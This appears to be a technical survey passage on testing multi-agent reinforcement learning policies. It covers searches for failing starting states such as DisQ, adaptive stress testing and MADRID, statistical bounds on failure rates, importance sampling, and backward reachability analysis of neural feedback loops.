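The tester first chooses what the search may vary, usually the starting positions and speeds of all the agents, and sometimes noise, weather or the behaviour of outsiders. Leaving out an important variable can make the search ineffective. In Simple Spread with two agents, Gross and colleagues let a search algorithm set the agents' starting positions while the simulator randomised the rest of the starting state for every run. The agents' positions explained only 7.0% of the variation in reward. In another of their games the figure was 0.4%, so the search controlled almost none of what made a run good or bad.

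The tester then defines failure, picks a search method and decides how many simulations to run. The definition of failure affects the choice of method, because some methods need a score that worsens gradually as the system gets closer to failing.

The last step is to rerun the failures, since some may have happened by chance. Suppose a policy fails by chance in 5% of runs from every starting state. A tester who tries 1,000 starting states once each will record about 50 failures, although none of those states is worse than the rest. With fresh random numbers, only two or three of the 50 would fail a second time. In a deterministic simulator, a repeat gives the same result, so the tester should shift the starting state slightly and see whether the failure persists.

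### Random sampling and genetic search

Random sampling draws starts evenly from the operating range. If a fraction p of starts fails, finding the first failure takes 1/p runs on average. In the two-agent example, about 41% of the starts in the recorded range fail, so the average is between two and three runs. A policy that rarely fails needs many more. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart, and it failed from 226 of 100,000 random starts. At that rate, finding a failure should take 442 runs on average, and random sampling took an average of 492 over 20 repetitions.

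With random sampling, the share of runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate over the whole range. Most of the more sophisticated methods don't provide this estimate.

A genetic search looks for starting states where the policy does badly by combining and altering the worst ones found so far. The version that Gross and colleagues used runs the policy from 200 random starting states and keeps the two with the lowest reward as parents. It produces the next 200 by mixing the parents' coordinates at random and changing each coordinate with probability 0.1. A budget of 1,000 runs allows only five generations.

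This search works if the reward falls gradually towards the failures. In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one and can't guide the search towards failures.

### DisQ: selecting starts where the agents' estimates disagree

Gross and colleagues also propose a filter, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), that discards unpromising starts before anyone simulates them. It applies to teams trained by Q-learning on a shared reward. Agent i's value estimate for action a, given its observation o_i, is Q_i(o_i, a). Since the agents share one reward, their best estimates ought to agree roughly. DisQ adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

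D(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of | max Q_i(o_i, a) − max Q_j(o_j, a) |

where each maximum is over the agent's own actions a. If three agents expect −40, −42 and −47, then D = 2 + 7 + 5 = 14. DisQ selects the start s for a run if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ.

The tester sets λ by running 25 episodes, recording D at the start of each, and taking the 90% quantile, so that about one start in ten should pass. With so few episodes, the actual share varied between about 4% and 25%. A 99% quantile was much less reliable. It should have passed 1% of starts but passed between 0.4% and 12.1%.

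The filter needs one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. With random sampling, the tester skips every start below the threshold. In a genetic search, the tester gives these starts the worst possible score, which keeps them from becoming parents.

A large gap is a sign of bad estimates, which are not the same as danger. If every agent saw the whole state and estimated its value exactly, D would be zero everywhere, including at states from which the team is bound to fail. In the two-agent example, suppose both agents use one network that takes an agent's own deviation and its partner's as inputs. At (2, 2), both agents give it the same two numbers and get the same estimate, so D is exactly zero and DisQ skips a start from which the pair diverges.

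DisQ also requires access to separate value estimates that it can compare. PPO does not estimate the value of individual actions, and many multi-agent algorithms train a single critic for the whole team.

### How much DisQ helped

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments. Simple Spread had two to six agents and the others had two. In Speaker Listener, one agent can talk but not move and must guide the other to the right landmark. In Coin Collector, the agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight. They tested each combination of environment and number of agents with a "centralised" team, whose agents share one network, and a "decentralised" team, whose agents each have their own, for a total of 16 configurations.

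Each method had a budget of 25,000 episodes, in 25 repetitions of 1,000. Starts that DisQ skipped counted against the budget, so its variants executed only 2,727 to 9,789 episodes. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was at or below the 5th percentile of rewards from random testing of the same policy. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5%, or somewhat more where many episodes tie at the threshold.

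The best result came from decentralised Speaker Listener, where genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 executed episodes. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 episodes, a rate that would give about 222 in 4,444. Genetic search without DisQ found 2,691 failures, more than with DisQ, but it executed all 25,000 episodes.

The table shows the percentage of executed episodes that failed, with three agents in Simple Spread.

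| Environment | Training | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Decentralised | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener | Centralised | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread | Decentralised | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
| Simple Spread | Centralised | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector | Decentralised | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
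| Coin Collector | Centralised | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Decentralised | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Centralised | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Adding DisQ to random sampling raised the failure rate significantly in ten of the 16 configurations. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate in only half of them, although some of the gains were large. In centralised Simple Spread with three agents, DisQ made both methods worse at finding failures. The starts it picked from random samples failed less often than average, and it cut the failure rate of genetic search from 20.7% to 5.9%.

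DisQ did not help in decentralised Coin Collector either. In the centralised version, both the failure rate and the average reward rose, because the selected starts led to more very bad runs and more very good ones. In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method made a practical difference. The wizard has little to do at the beginning of that game, so the start is a weak predictor of the outcome.

The results also depend on how far training has progressed. Gross and colleagues tested a centralised Simple Spread team after 10 million of its 100 million training steps, and random starts selected by DisQ failed in only 2.7% of runs. The value estimates were still poor at that stage, so the gaps between them carried little information. A tester could check for this with little computation by running a few hundred unselected starts alongside the selected ones.

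Some of the failures these searches found seem to involve trouble between agents. In decentralised Simple Spread with two agents, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failing runs and 21.7% of the others. But nobody sorted the failures by type, so the 1,008 failures in Speaker Listener could be variations on a few mistakes, especially since genetic search creates new starting states from old ones.

### Failures that develop during a run

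DisQ checks only the starting state, so it misses teams whose agents agree at first but disagree later. Gross and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 5,000 random starts per configuration and recording D at every step. Decentralised Simple Spread with two agents had 291 failures. D exceeded the threshold at the start in 22.3% of them, only later in 59.5%, and never in 18.2%. In centralised Knight Wizard Zombies, D never exceeded the threshold in 85.4% of the failures, so monitoring it at every step would also have missed them.

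Monitoring D throughout the run could catch some of the late failures, but it would require simulating every start. For the decentralised Simple Spread team, D crossed the threshold at some point in 81.8% of failing runs and 37.6% of the rest. For the centralised team, the figures were 26.2% and 25.2%, too close for the signal to be useful.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing attacks the problem of late failures differently, by letting an adversary interfere at every step. The adversary is itself a reinforcement learner. Its actions are disturbances, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or the moves of other traffic, and its goal is to bring about the most probable failure. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the objective as

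maximize P(x₀ | s₀) · P(x₁ | s₁) · … subject to the run ending in failure,

where P(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. The adversary's reward has three parts. At each step it receives log P(x | s), which is close to zero for an ordinary disturbance and very negative for a freakish one. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus. A run that ends without one costs a penalty equal to the miss distance, for example how far apart two ships stayed, so that near misses teach the adversary something.

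The probability term changes which failures the search finds. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes each deviation in the two-agent example at every step. The pair starts at rest at (0, 0) and diverges if noise carries it to (1.001, 1.001). A single push of 1.001 to both agents would be enough, but it is a ten-sigma event for each. Ten pushes that grow from 0.08 to 0.22 have the same effect, because the pair keeps most of each push until the next one arrives. Relative to no noise, the single push has a log probability of about −100 and the series about −22, so the series is around 10³⁴ times as likely. A tester who looks only for the smallest number of disturbances would report the single push and miss the much likelier series.

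Sitorus and colleagues applied the method to a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. The adversary steered two other ships by choosing their waypoints, and the reward discouraged abrupt turns so that the traffic would look plausible. An earlier version with one adversarial ship had produced only near-collisions. They report that the trained adversary also worked in different encounters and could be made effective against another version of the avoidance system. However, they already knew that the avoidance system could respond to only one ship at a time, so the case is weak evidence that the method finds unknown weaknesses. The avoidance system also followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy.

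The tester has to decide what the adversary may control. Noise and outside traffic are fair choices. If the adversary takes over a teammate, the run no longer shows what the trained team does, although it may still show what happens when one member breaks down. If the adversary finishes training without finding a failure, the team may still fail in situations that this adversary missed.

### Errors in observations and actions

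Research on deliberate attacks suggests which disturbances to include in the search. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) disturbed the observations and actions of teams of three or six simulated predators chasing prey. Disturbing both together reduced the reward more than disturbing either alone in 10 of 12 settings. The largest drop was 9.9%, for a team of three when all three were attacked.

For that team, the combination lowered the reward by only about four points more than the better single attack, while individual episodes had a standard deviation of about 90. The reward was 195 without interference, 177 with random disturbances of both kinds, and 175 with the optimized attack, so random noise revealed most of the fragility here. Guo and colleagues also infer that policies in this environment are more sensitive to errors in their observations than to errors in their actions. Tests that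 vary only the starting positions would miss both sensitivities.

Some agents' errors also matter more than others'. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a poor action by one agent does not necessarily make the team fail. They therefore used an evolutionary search to pick, at each step, the agents whose worst actions would harm the team most. Testers with many agents and few runs could use the same approach to decide which agents to disturb.

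### Searches that reward variety

Genetic searches and adversaries tend to return to the first weakness they find. Quality-diversity search counters this by dividing the situations into cells and keeping the worst one found in each. The best-known multi-agent example is MADRID, which Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). They used it to test TiZero, a team of ten learned football players that had trained for 45 days and was the strongest at the time in the full eleven-a-side version of Google Research Football.

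A test situation consisted of positions for 20 outfield players and the ball. The position of the ball determined which of 160 cells on the pitch the situation belonged to. MADRID scored each situation by regret, an estimate of how much better another team would have done from there:

regret = V(reference team against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

V is 1 if the team named first scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if there is no goal within 128 steps. The 51 reference teams were 48 versions of TiZero from earlier in its training and three simple built-in bots. The search repeatedly took a stored situation, moved the players and the ball by small random amounts, played the new version four times, and kept it if its average regret was higher than that of the situation already in the cell.

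High regret is a better search target than low reward because regret stays low when no reference team could have done better, however badly the match goes. In the two-agent example, the regret at (2, 2) is high because a reference pair with its gain fixed at 0.15 settles from there. The estimated regret is only a lower bound, since a team better than any of the references might exist.

On random situations, TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams. After the search, a nominally weaker team outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored situations, and the reference team scored in about 70%. The search eventually found situations with high regret all over the pitch, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a later account of the experiment, also reports. A comparison search that kept the same cells but drew every new situation from scratch did worse, so making small changes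 to stored situations helped.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the worst cases. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside and shot into their own goal when under no pressure. They always sprinted, which made them poor at stopping an opponent who walked with the ball. They also shot from narrow angles when a better-placed teammate was free. Findings like these are more useful to an engineer than a failure rate. But the search did not require the stored positions to be reachable in a real match. The regret figures are also probably somewhat too high, because keeping the highest of many four-game averages favours lucky results.

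Prior random testing (PRT) varies the tests without using a reward. Lin and colleagues place each new test as far as possible from the earlier ones, one variable at a time. If the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 have been used on a scale from 0 to 1, the next is about 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, whereas 0.5 is only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. This rule places more tests near the edges of the range, where tasks are often hardest. If the tester expects the hardest cases in the middle, a simple transformation concentrates the tests there instead.

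The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. The last column gives the best result from four published methods that use rewards or trained models.

| Task | PRT | Random sampling | Best of four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 658 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

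In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the four methods compared with PRT were all slower than random sampling. In Mountain Car, the failures were not quite where the tester had expected them, but the low rewards around them led MDPFuzz straight to them. MDPFuzz's count of 96 runs seems to leave out the 2,000 successful runs it needed as preparation. In Humanoid, PRT's lead over two of the four methods was not statistically significant.

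All of these tasks have a single agent. Lin and colleagues suggest starting the agents close together in Simple Spread but did not test this. The edge rule would do well in the two-agent example, because two of the four corners of the range, (2, 2) and (−2, −2), fail at once, while the other two settle. With more agents, the weak point may be a particular arrangement in the middle of the range, and the tester's guess about where to look would matter more.

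Most of these methods can run in a common test harness. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that wraps a simulator's reset and step functions, so a tester can set the starting state, disturb a run at any step and log the results. The tool works with the standard interfaces for single-agent and multi-agent environments, and the DisQ experiments used it. It cannot yet run tests in parallel.

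The tool's two multi-agent cases are demonstrations. In Waterworld, where agents hunt food and avoid poison, the tests varied the amounts of both, and the team rarely collected more than 8 points. In Connect Four, the tests varied the column where the first player dropped the opening coin. The second player won after four of the seven openings and lost after the other three.

### Why a list of failures is not a region

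The Connect Four test is complete because there are only seven openings and the tester tried them all. A tester can't try every start when positions and speeds are continuous, and a list of failing starts doesn't show what happens between them. In the two-agent example, (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both fail, but the midpoint between them is the equilibrium. A boundary drawn around the known failures would therefore include good states and omit bad ones that the search never reached.

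In their single-agent tasks, Lin and colleagues found both solid blocks of failures and isolated failures surrounded by successes. The blocks appeared in the same places for policies trained with different algorithms. Testers can outline a block with enough tests, but finding an isolated failure gives them almost no information about nearby situations.

The density of failures in a list is also misleading, because it depends on the search as much as on the policy. When the *Gimitest* tool ran three methods on one lunar lander, the evolutionary and fuzzing searches returned tight clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when pushed down and to the right. In Cart Pole, a quality-diversity search found many failures but missed a group at the left edge of the track. Genetic search with DisQ had a 22.7% failure rate in Speaker Listener, but that rate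 describes the starts the search selected, and users of the system would see failures less often.

To turn the list of failing states into a region, a tester needs a rule that classifies the states nobody has run, such as a learned failure predictor, and an estimate of how often the rule is wrong. Successful runs are as important as failures for this, so a tester who has stored only the failures will have to repeat much of the work.

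## Turning test results into a region with a stated confidence

The runs already described for the two-agent example are enough for a first guess at a map. The pair diverges from (2, 2) and (1.4, 0) but settles from (1.3, 0) and (2, −2). One rule that fits all four runs is to call a start safe if the sum of the two deviations is between −1.3 and 1.3, inclusive. This rule classifies every start in the range, but it wrongly rejects (1, 1), from which the pair settles, and wrongly accepts (2, −0.7), from which the pair diverges. About 0.35% of the starts it accepts fail. A tester who can't solve the equations has to discover this with further runs.

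### Sampling near the boundary

With more variables, testers usually fit a statistical model instead of guessing a formula. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a Gaussian process, which gives a failure prediction for every state and an estimate of its own uncertainty there. The next start to run is the one with the lowest value of

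|prediction − 0.5| − κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts. This favours uncertain states near the estimated boundary, where a wrong prediction is most likely. Some starts are random, in case there is a failing patch elsewhere. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) adds a preference for samples that differ from one another, since ten runs at almost the same point on the boundary reveal little more than one.

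Dietrich and colleagues tested their method on a car braking behind another. They used a formula that assumed braking at 8 m/s² to identify supposedly safe starting states, then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of those starting states led to a collision, and in the fitted model, the failures lay in a small area near the edge of the supposedly safe region.

### DreamTest, a learned failure predictor

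Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, present a predictor for agents whose test runs are slow or expensive. Earlier predictors learn only from each episode's starting conditions and whether it failed. DreamTest also learns from the step-by-step log of the agent's training. It fits a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, the agent's next action, the reward, and whether the episode ends and fails. Given a new start, the world model generates several imaginary episodes and scores each one:

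score = sum over steps of (chance that the episode ends at this step) × (predicted failure at this step)

The average is the score for that start. It takes about a millisecond to compute and requires neither the simulator nor the real policy.

Xu and colleagues tested it on a car that parks, a humanoid that must stay upright and a camera-guided car on a track (DonkeyCar). The table gives accuracy as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. "Novel failures" are confirmed failures among 50 proposed tests, with the best search algorithm for each predictor.

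| Task | Failure rate | Accuracy, DreamTest | Accuracy, best other | Novel failures, DreamTest | Novel failures, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.120 | 0.061 | 14.5 | 11.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.198 | 0.177 | 21.5 | 17.6 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.422 | 0.304 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

Neither of the leads on Humanoid is statistically significant. The imaginary episodes mattered most on DonkeyCar, where removing them cut accuracy by more than half. They made almost no difference on Humanoid, probably because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

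The experiments also correct two errors in earlier evaluations. The first is to treat the outcomes in a training log as current, when the agent may have improved since they were recorded. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged starts with the final agent, the outcome changed for 2% of them in Parking, 8% in Humanoid and 10% in DonkeyCar. In Parking, well over half of the recorded failures now passed. The second error is to count known failures as discoveries. Some searches start from logged failures and can return them unchanged. In DonkeyCar, a genetic search guided by DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of logged ones.

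All three benchmarks have a single agent, so the experiments don't show how well the world model would predict the way agents react to each other, which it would have to do for a team. The score also only ranks starts by risk. Training oversamples failures, so a score of 0.2 does not mean a 20% chance of failure. To get a region from the score, the tester has to choose a cutoff, treat every start that scores below it as safe, and measure how often those starts fail.

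### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a share p of the starts in a region fails, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and N = 299, this is just under 5%. A tester who sees 299 runs without a failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The general formula is

N = ln β / ln(1 − p)

where β is the accepted chance of a misleading result, here 0.05. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many runs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs instead of 299 for the 1% limit.

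The region must be fixed before the tester draws these runs. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens otherwise. Its algorithm keeps adjusting a region until few enough of 2,000 sampled states leave it at the next step. In one test it stopped only when none left. That result would support a limit of 1.03% on the share of states that leave, if the algorithm had not used the same samples to decide when to stop. With 2,000 fresh samples, the limit averaged 1.11% over ten trials.

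The limit also holds only for the distribution of starts that the tester sampled. In the two-agent example, a tester who draws 299 starts uniformly at random from the accepted region has about a one in three chance of seeing no failure, and would then correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But the failures all lie in four small patches, around (2, −0.7) and its mirror images. If the agents usually start near one of those points after deployment, most of their runs could fail.

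When each agent has its own requirement, the tester can check them all with the same runs at the price of slightly wider margins. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for fixed joint policies in games with two or three players. For m requirements, N runs and a total error chance δ, the margin on each estimated success rate is

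√( ln(2m/δ) / 2N )

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one requirement, 4.9 for three and 5.5 for ten. In one game, an agent had to collect an apple without being zapped in at least 80% of episodes. It succeeded in 81.7% of the test runs, but the margin of error gave a range from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the test was inconclusive. A conclusive result would take about 6,400 runs if the estimate stayed the same. The formula for this margin gives an unnecessarily wide range when failures are rare. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 4.3% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives a limit below 0.4%.

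### Reweighting cases picked by a search

Importance sampling corrects for a search's preference for dangerous starts by giving each run the weight

(chance of drawing this start in normal use) / (chance that the test method draws it)

Suppose the tester in the two-agent example suspects 1% of the accepted region, and that part contains all the failures. Half of the runs start there, and the other half are spread evenly over the whole region. About 17% of the runs fail. This samples each suspect start 50.5 times as often as even sampling would, so each failure is counted as 1/50.5 of a failure. The corrected failure rate is 0.35%, which matches the true rate for the region.

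The tester needs the runs drawn from the whole region because the suspect area may miss some failures. These runs keep the estimate unbiased even then, and they prevent any weight from becoming huge. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a similar mixture. The tester also has to know how likely the method was to draw each start. Genetic search and hill climbing don't provide that probability, so the failures they find can help locate the suspect area but can't be counted in the estimate.

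Weighted failures no longer follow the pass/fail arithmetic. In their work on importance sampling, Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement:

limit = weighted failure rate + √( 2V ln(2/β) / N ) + 7 W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. The last term is expensive in short tests. In the example above, with 1,000 runs, it alone adds 1.7 percentage points and the limit is 2.1%. A thousand ordinary runs would typically give 0.8% or 0.9%. Reweighting gives the lower limit only beyond about 40,000 runs.

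Dietrich and colleagues also tested a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. With a million runs each, importance sampling gave a limit of 1.38% and ordinary sampling 1.43%, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the fitted map had missed some failures.

### How the space grows with the number of agents

Three agents with four variables each, such as position and speed in two directions, have 12 variables in total. Dividing each variable into ten levels gives 10¹² cells. A simulator that completes a thousand runs a second would need about 32 years to try each cell once. Adding a fourth agent would raise this to about 317,000 years.

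The sample sizes above do not grow with the number of variables. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) points out that the error in estimating the volume of a region of attraction depends instead on the number of runs. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) estimates this volume for a network of 100 coupled oscillators, which has far too many variables for a grid.

Volume, however, can be a poor guide to danger when there are many variables. A block of failures that spans two-thirds of the range of each of 12 variables fills only 0.8% of the space, so a region that contains such a block can satisfy a 1% limit. The tester would know that failures are rare under even sampling, but not that most settings of any one variable can occur in a failure.

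Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, combine a learned map with such a test for three cars that must not collide. The problem has nine variables, and grid methods become impractical beyond about five. A neural network proposes a safe region, and fresh runs test it. An earlier version of the method accepted only regions with no observed failures. Allowing a few failures enlarged the region by 45%, while the guaranteed share of safe starts fell from 99.999% to 99.974%. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies a similar statistical correction to another three-car problem with nine variables.

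Checking agents in pairs also limits the growth, since a collision involves two agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the chance of any collision is at most the sum of the chances for the pairs. But a pair's behaviour depends on its neighbours. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) replaces the neighbours with average behaviour measured in 1,000 separate runs. These averages have their own errors, so the resulting figure is not a guaranteed upper limit.

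### SCORE: estimating the worst case from extreme values

The tests so far allow a small share of a region to fail. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) instead estimates the worst value anywhere in the region. It starts from a candidate Lyapunov function V and a set of states where V is below some level. If V falls along the motion from every state in that set except the equilibrium, the set lies in the region of attraction. The worst value is therefore the highest rate of change of V over those states, and it must be negative.

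The procedure has four steps:

1. Start many samples across the region and move each one towards higher rates of change, with some random noise.
2. Divide the samples into blocks and keep only the highest rate in each block.
3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and calculate its upper end point, the estimated ceiling.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled maxima to get an upper confidence limit for the ceiling, and accept the region if that limit is negative and the distribution fits the data.

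A binary search then looks for the largest set that passes.

The end point is μ − σ/ξ, where μ, σ and ξ are the fitted location, scale and shape, and ξ is negative. If μ = −0.30, σ = 0.05 and ξ = −0.25, the end point is −0.10 and the region looks stable. If ξ is −0.10 instead, the end point is +0.20 and the region fails. According to the theory, ξ for an ordinary rounded peak is −2 divided by the number of variables. The end point is then σ above μ with two variables and 250σ above it with 500, so a small error in the shape matters much more in large systems.

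The method assumes that the sampling has run long enough to reach its long-term distribution, that the blocks are large enough, and that the highest rate occurs at isolated peaks, not on a plateau. A separate analysis must already have certified a small area around the equilibrium. The rate of change must also be continuous. A policy that jumps between discrete actions can violate this condition, and the jump in gain in the two-agent example does violate it.

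On a standard oscillator with two variables, an exact algebraic method certified 95% of the true region of attraction. SCORE certified 83% with the same V at 99% confidence, but only 37% with a simpler V of its own. The largest test had 500 variables and finished within ten minutes at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, while none of the exact methods handled more than 20. But that system was linear, so an engineer could determine its stability directly from the eigenvalues of its matrix. The test shows that the computation scales, but not that the method can find a hidden bad state among hundreds of interacting learned policies. Zanotta and colleagues call the result a "conditional statistical certificate" because finite runs cannot confirm the sampling assumption.

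### Regions for systems with noise

If the system is noisy, the same starting state may settle in one run and diverge in the next. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) defines the p-region of attraction as the set of all starting states from which the system settles with probability at least p. This probability comes from the noise in the system, not from the choice of test cases.

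They train a neural network to approximate a function V that falls on average, and use a solver to prove that it does so throughout a region where V is below a level c. A run that starts at V(x₀) then stays in the region and settles with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c

If V starts at a fifth of c, the guarantee is 80%. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with 20 coins and on average never gains has at most a 20% chance of reaching 100. The trained function was unreliable close to the equilibrium, so Su and colleagues used a simpler function there and multiplied the two guarantees.

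Su and colleagues' only example has two variables. The region they verified was larger than those from two conventional methods. From one starting point outside the region of attraction of the noise-free system, more than 10% of 10,000 simulated runs still settled, so noise can sometimes help. The method requires the equations of the system, and the noise must vanish at the equilibrium. Robots whose sensors stay noisy at rest don't meet that condition. Su and colleagues name larger systems as the main open problem, since both training and verification then require much more computation.

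### What a statistical statement leaves open

A held-out test supports a claim with two probabilities, such as 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of starts fail. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that the permitted failure rate can be unacceptable in safety-critical uses. A fleet that makes a million starts a year could have 1,000 failures and still satisfy the claim. The claim also no longer bounds the failure rate if another agent steers the system towards the failing states.

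Errors can also build up over time. Suppose a test shows that 99.9% of the states in a region remain in it after one step. If every step carried an independent 0.1% chance of leaving, 63% of runs would leave within 1,000 steps. The true figure could be higher or lower, because after the first step the states no longer follow the distribution the tester sampled. A proof that the region is invariant would cover every state and every later step.

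That proof would still depend on the equations behind it. In the braking example, the region came from a formula that was correct for a car braking at 8 m/s², and the collisions appeared only in sampled runs with weaker brakes.

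## Computing backwards from a collision to the states that lead to it

A tester who knows the environment's equations can calculate where a whole set of joint states leads, instead of running the policy from one state at a time. The calculation covers every state in the set, including small regions that lead to failure and that random runs might miss.

Forward reachability starts from the agents' possible starting states and computes the set of states they can be in after one step, two steps and so on. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, no run can fail within those steps. Backward reachability starts from the forbidden states and computes the states from which the agents enter them. These states form the unstable region for the chosen number of steps.

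### Two steps back in the two-agent example

Suppose the bad set is every joint state with x₁ of at least 2.2. Outside the inner square, agent 1's next deviation is 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂, so the states that reach the bad set in one step satisfy

0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ ≥ 2.2

Within the operating range, only (2, 2) meets this condition. Applying the rule twice gives the condition for two steps:

0.8(0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂) + 0.3(0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂) = 0.73x₁ + 0.48x₂ ≥ 2.2

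The single point has grown into a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 1.54) and (1.70, 2).

These formulas hold only while the pair stays outside the square. If a tester ignored this and continued for 13 steps, the formula would wrongly include (1.3, 0), a state from which the pair settles. A correct calculation has to treat the two gains as separate cases, and a neural network can have far more than two. Its most common building block, the ReLU unit, passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. A network with 40 such units has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula.

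The answer also depends on which actions the calculation allows. Suppose no action can exceed 0.7 in size:

| Set | States it contains | Condition for reaching x₁ ≥ 2.2 in one step |
|---|---|---|
| Backreachable set | Some allowed action leads to the bad set | x₁ ≥ 1.875 |
| Backprojection set | The given policies lead to the bad set | 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ ≥ 2.2, while actions stay within the limit |
| Unavoidable set | Every allowed action leads to the bad set | x₁ ≥ 3.625 |

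Someone testing frozen policies needs the backprojection set. The backreachable set includes (2, −2), from which the present policies bring agent 1 down to 1. The unavoidable set is empty within the operating range because every state there is viable. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) computes an unavoidable set for pairs of agents, as the region from which no sequence of actions can prevent a near-collision.

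### Why the computed set has to be too large

A network can't simply be run in reverse, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero may have had any negative number as its input, and the weight matrices generally have no inverse. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) therefore computes an over-approximation, a simpler set that is certain to contain the true backprojection set. No start outside this set can lead to the bad set in the given number of steps, but a start inside it may not lead there either. An under-approximation can't prove safety because it might leave out states that fail, although it can prove that certain states reach a goal.

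An earlier paper, Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, gives a recipe that needs only forward analysis of the network:

1. Ignore the network and use the limits on the actions to find a box that contains the backreachable set.
2. Find linear functions that bound the network's output from above and below throughout that box.
3. Find a smaller box that contains every state from which some action between those bounds leads to the bad set.

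The tester computes the boxes by solving linear programs, which are optimization problems with only linear formulas and are quick to solve. To go back another step, the tester uses the new box as the bad set. An extra round of refinement made the sets up to 88% less conservative.

The same paper describes a robot with an obstacle in its path, where backward sets prove safety but forward sets don't. The robot passes above or below the obstacle depending on where it starts. Forward tools often use a single convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set that covers both routes must also cover the obstacle between them, so the tool can't prove that the robot avoids it. The backward set of the obstacle doesn't touch the robot's starting area, which proves that the robot won't hit the obstacle.

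Both kinds of set can become looser with each step. Suppose both deviations in the two-agent example start between 1.9 and 2.1, and a difference of more than 0.2 between them counts as a failure. The true difference halves at every step, so no run fails. After one step, the smallest box containing every possible state lets each deviation range from 2.09 to 2.31. A box doesn't record which values of x₁ and x₂ occur together, so this one allows a difference of 0.22, which causes a false alarm. After five steps the boxes allow a difference of 0.32, although the true difference is at most about 0.006.

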